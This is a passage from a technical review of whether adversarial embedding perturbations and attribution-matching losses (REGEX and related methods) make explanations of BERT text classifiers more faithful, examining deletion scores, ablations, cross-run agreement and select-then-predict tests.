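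| Dataset | Random tokens | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.20, 0.34 | 0.06, 0.30 | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.03, 0.19 |
| IMDB | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.32, 0.54 | 0.09, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.22 |
| Yelp | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.54 | 0.04, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.13 | 0.02, 0.29 |
| Digital music | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.42 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.01, −0.06 |
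| Pantry | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.22, 0.35 | −0.05, 0.37 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.11, −0.01 |
| Instruments | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.42 | 0.03, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.06 |

(Gradient-times-input is never more than 0.02 away from integrated gradients.)

DeepLift and scaled attention improved on every dataset by both measures. Integrated gradients and plain attention improved clearly on SST and Yelp, but on the Amazon reviews they improved little and sometimes got worse. Random tokens became far more sufficient on the Amazon datasets, and on two of the three they also became less comprehensive. Both changes would follow if REGEX had made the model more tolerant of missing words.

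Li and colleagues state in their abstract that REGEX improves these scores "in all settings", but acknowledge in their results that several comprehensiveness scores fell. On instruments, integrated gradients fell from 0.29 to 0.19, but the score for random tokens fell just as much, so integrated gradients kept its lead over random tokens. On pantry goods, attention fell from 0.31 to 0.14 and lost its whole lead.

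Subtracting the random-token score is a rough correction because scores can't exceed 1. When random tokens score 0.52, the largest possible lead is 0.48. Integrated gradients' lead on instruments rose from about 1% to about 12% of the maximum, which looks better than a rise from 0.01 to 0.06.

The baseline numbers also match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras to two decimals, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, while Li and colleagues averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Shorter selections should lower both scores for any given model, so this difference can't explain the increases and may hide part of them. Other differences in training between the two studies could have raised or lowered the scores.

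An attribution method's lead over random tokens can grow simply because the model comes to rely on fewer words, since any decent ranking then beats a random one by more. Scaled attention gives a rough check on this, because it was the best of the five methods on every dataset under ordinary fine-tuning. After virtual adversarial training, DeepLift's lead in sufficiency rose from a third of scaled attention's lead to slightly more than scaled attention's on SST, and from a sixth to nearly all of it on IMDB. A wider spread between good and bad rankings would not by itself let DeepLift catch up with scaled attention in this way. The important words may simply have become easier to find, but that would still be an improvement for someone reading the explanations.

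### Which loss is responsible

In Li and colleagues' ablation on SST, DeepLift still scored 0.64 for sufficiency and 0.44 for comprehensiveness without the matching loss, compared with 0.42 and 0.25 after ordinary fine-tuning. With the matching loss alone, it scored 0.42 and 0.17. Most of DeepLift's gain therefore depends on the other two losses, which the main ablation removes together under the name "robustness improvement".

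An appendix reports results with the gradient penalty and the virtual adversarial loss removed one at a time, and the raw scores are puzzling. The sufficiency of integrated gradients was 0.42 with the matching loss alone, 0.33 when training also included the gradient penalty, and 0.40 when it included the virtual adversarial loss instead. Li and colleagues suggest that the two losses interact, or that the results are noisy.

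Subtracting the scores of random tokens resolves most of the puzzle. Each pair in this table gives sufficiency, then comprehensiveness. The last three columns again show leads over random tokens.

| Added to the classification loss | Random tokens | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Matching | 0.38, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.21 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.08 |
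| Matching, gradient penalty | 0.27, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.10 |
| Matching, virtual adversarial | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.21 |
| Gradient penalty, virtual adversarial | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.22, 0.23 |
| All three | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.41, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.21 |

Adding the virtual adversarial loss to the matching loss raised the sufficiency lead of integrated gradients from 0.04 to 0.17 and that of scaled attention from 0.16 to 0.31. The gradient penalty had a much smaller effect on both. DeepLift's lead, by contrast, became large only when training included both losses.

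These numbers are the closest thing to direct evidence that virtual adversarial training improves attributions in BERT. However, no model added only the virtual adversarial loss, the ablation covers one dataset, and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs. Even an ablation that isolated the loss would not show whether the perturbation or dropout produced the effect.

The model without the matching loss also had an unusually low F1 score of 85.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 89.7 for the full method and 90.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. SMART, which uses nearly the same virtual adversarial loss, did not reduce accuracy on SST-2. The high deletion scores in the main ablation therefore come from a model that had partly failed at its task and may depend on a few obvious words.

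The results also depended on how the matching loss scored each token. Integrated gradients give each token a vector, which REGEX reduces to one number by taking its length. When Li and colleagues averaged the vector's coordinates instead, F1 rose to 91.6, but DeepLift's sufficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.45, below the 0.64 it reached without any matching.

### Agreement between models with different starting weights

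REGEX also made explanations more consistent across training runs. Li and colleagues repeated the test by Zafar and colleagues, which measures the share of tokens in either model's top quarter that are in both top quarters. Two random rankings would score about 0.14.

Four models were trained with ordinary fine-tuning and four with REGEX, and tokens were ranked by scaled attention. Agreement between two models' top quarters of tokens rose for all six pairs, from an average of 0.36 to 0.49. For one pair, it rose from 0.36 to 0.56. If each top quarter held 20 tokens, that pair would share about 11 of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 14 after REGEX. With RoBERTa-large, the average rose from 0.40 to 0.54, although one pair gained only 0.03.

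The test also compares trained models with one whose upper layers are still random, because an attribution that mostly reflects the pretrained encoder would agree across models whatever they had learned. Zafar and colleagues found that token saliency agreed no more between two trained models (0.68 on average) than between a trained and an untrained one (0.69), over 16 combinations of model and dataset. Scaled attention distinguishes trained from untrained models better. In the BERT experiments, its agreement with the untrained model stayed at about 0.20 for both kinds of training, so the extra agreement between trained models after REGEX reflects something they learned.

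The matching loss alone may explain this result, because it trains attention directly and so affects the quantity this test measures. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test without the matching loss or with another attribution method, so the test provides no evidence about the effect of the perturbations.

### Training a new classifier on the selected words

In a select-then-predict test, a second classifier learns the task and makes its predictions from only the words that an attribution ranks highest. Li and colleagues kept the top 2% of words on IMDB, 10% on Yelp, and 20% on the other datasets.

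Words chosen by DeepLift from REGEX models gave a higher F1 score on all six datasets than words chosen from ordinary models, by 1.7 points on average. Scaled attention improved on five of the six, with an average gain of 1.1 points across all six. Plain attention got worse on four. The results for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients are identical in all 18 combinations of training and test data, including the standard deviations, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

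These gains are small compared with the changes in the deletion scores. On IMDB, DeepLift's sufficiency rose from 0.36 to 0.80, while the new classifier's F1 score rose only from 87.2 to 87.6. The words that DeepLift chose from the ordinary model were evidently informative already, since 2% of the text was enough to score within four points of the 91.1 reached with the full text. The ordinary model's low sufficiency must therefore come largely from how it reacts to fragments of text. The new classifier's score doesn't show whether the first model used those words, because any words that predict the label would produce a high score.

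Differences were larger when the new classifier was tested on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. Using the words DeepLift selected, a classifier trained on SST and tested on IMDB had an F1 score of 81.1 with REGEX and 64.0 without it. But using the words with the most attention, a classifier trained on Yelp and tested on SST scored 58.1 with REGEX and 69.8 without it.

### Other measurements after embedding perturbations

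Hu and colleagues tested a cleaner case by training BERT with the single-step method and no other new loss. They ran deletion tests on their attention layer and also measured its sensitivity, a score from Yin, Shi and colleagues' *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021). Sensitivity is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction when only the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens can be changed. A low value is supposed to mean that the attribution found tokens that matter.

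Sensitivity got worse on three of the four datasets after embedding-space adversarial training: from 0.013 to 0.016 on IMDB, from 0.016 to 0.017 on hate speech, and from 0.010 to 0.016 on Rotten Tomatoes. It improved on SST, from 0.009 to 0.005. This measure is biased against adversarial training, which aims to make every prediction harder to flip, so a robust model could score worse even if its attention identified the right words. Perturbing random tokens in the same way would provide a control, as deleting random tokens does for deletion-based measures. Yin and colleagues found that which explanations count as faithful depends substantially on the criterion, even without comparing differently trained models.

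Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, added FreeLB-style perturbations to a BERT model that learns to mark the words human annotators marked. The perturbations raised its token F1 against the annotators from 48.1 to 50.6 on film reviews and from 55.5 to 57.3 on a reading-comprehension dataset. These gains are several times the standard deviations over three runs. Removing another component, extra training texts with replaced names, places and numbers, reduced the scores by almost exactly as much. The paper concludes that robust models give better rationales, but the model learned from human rationales and was tested against more of them. The scores therefore measure plausibility and are little evidence of why the classifier chose its label.

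As of 2026, no one appears to have run deletion tests or planted-shortcut tests on encoders trained with the original FreeLB or SMART. Later related work mostly omits either the perturbations or the attributions. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small models such as BERT to match word scores from LIME, integrated gradients and a large language model. This resembles the matching half of REGEX, but without perturbing embeddings. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) trains DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so that its input gradients point in meaningful directions. It suggests that this could make text representations more interpretable, but it tests DistilBERT only for resistance to attacks.

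*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) states that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations for data other than images, the opposite of the effect REGEX reports, although it often gives image classifiers interpretable features. The paper cites other work for this and adds no measurements of its own.
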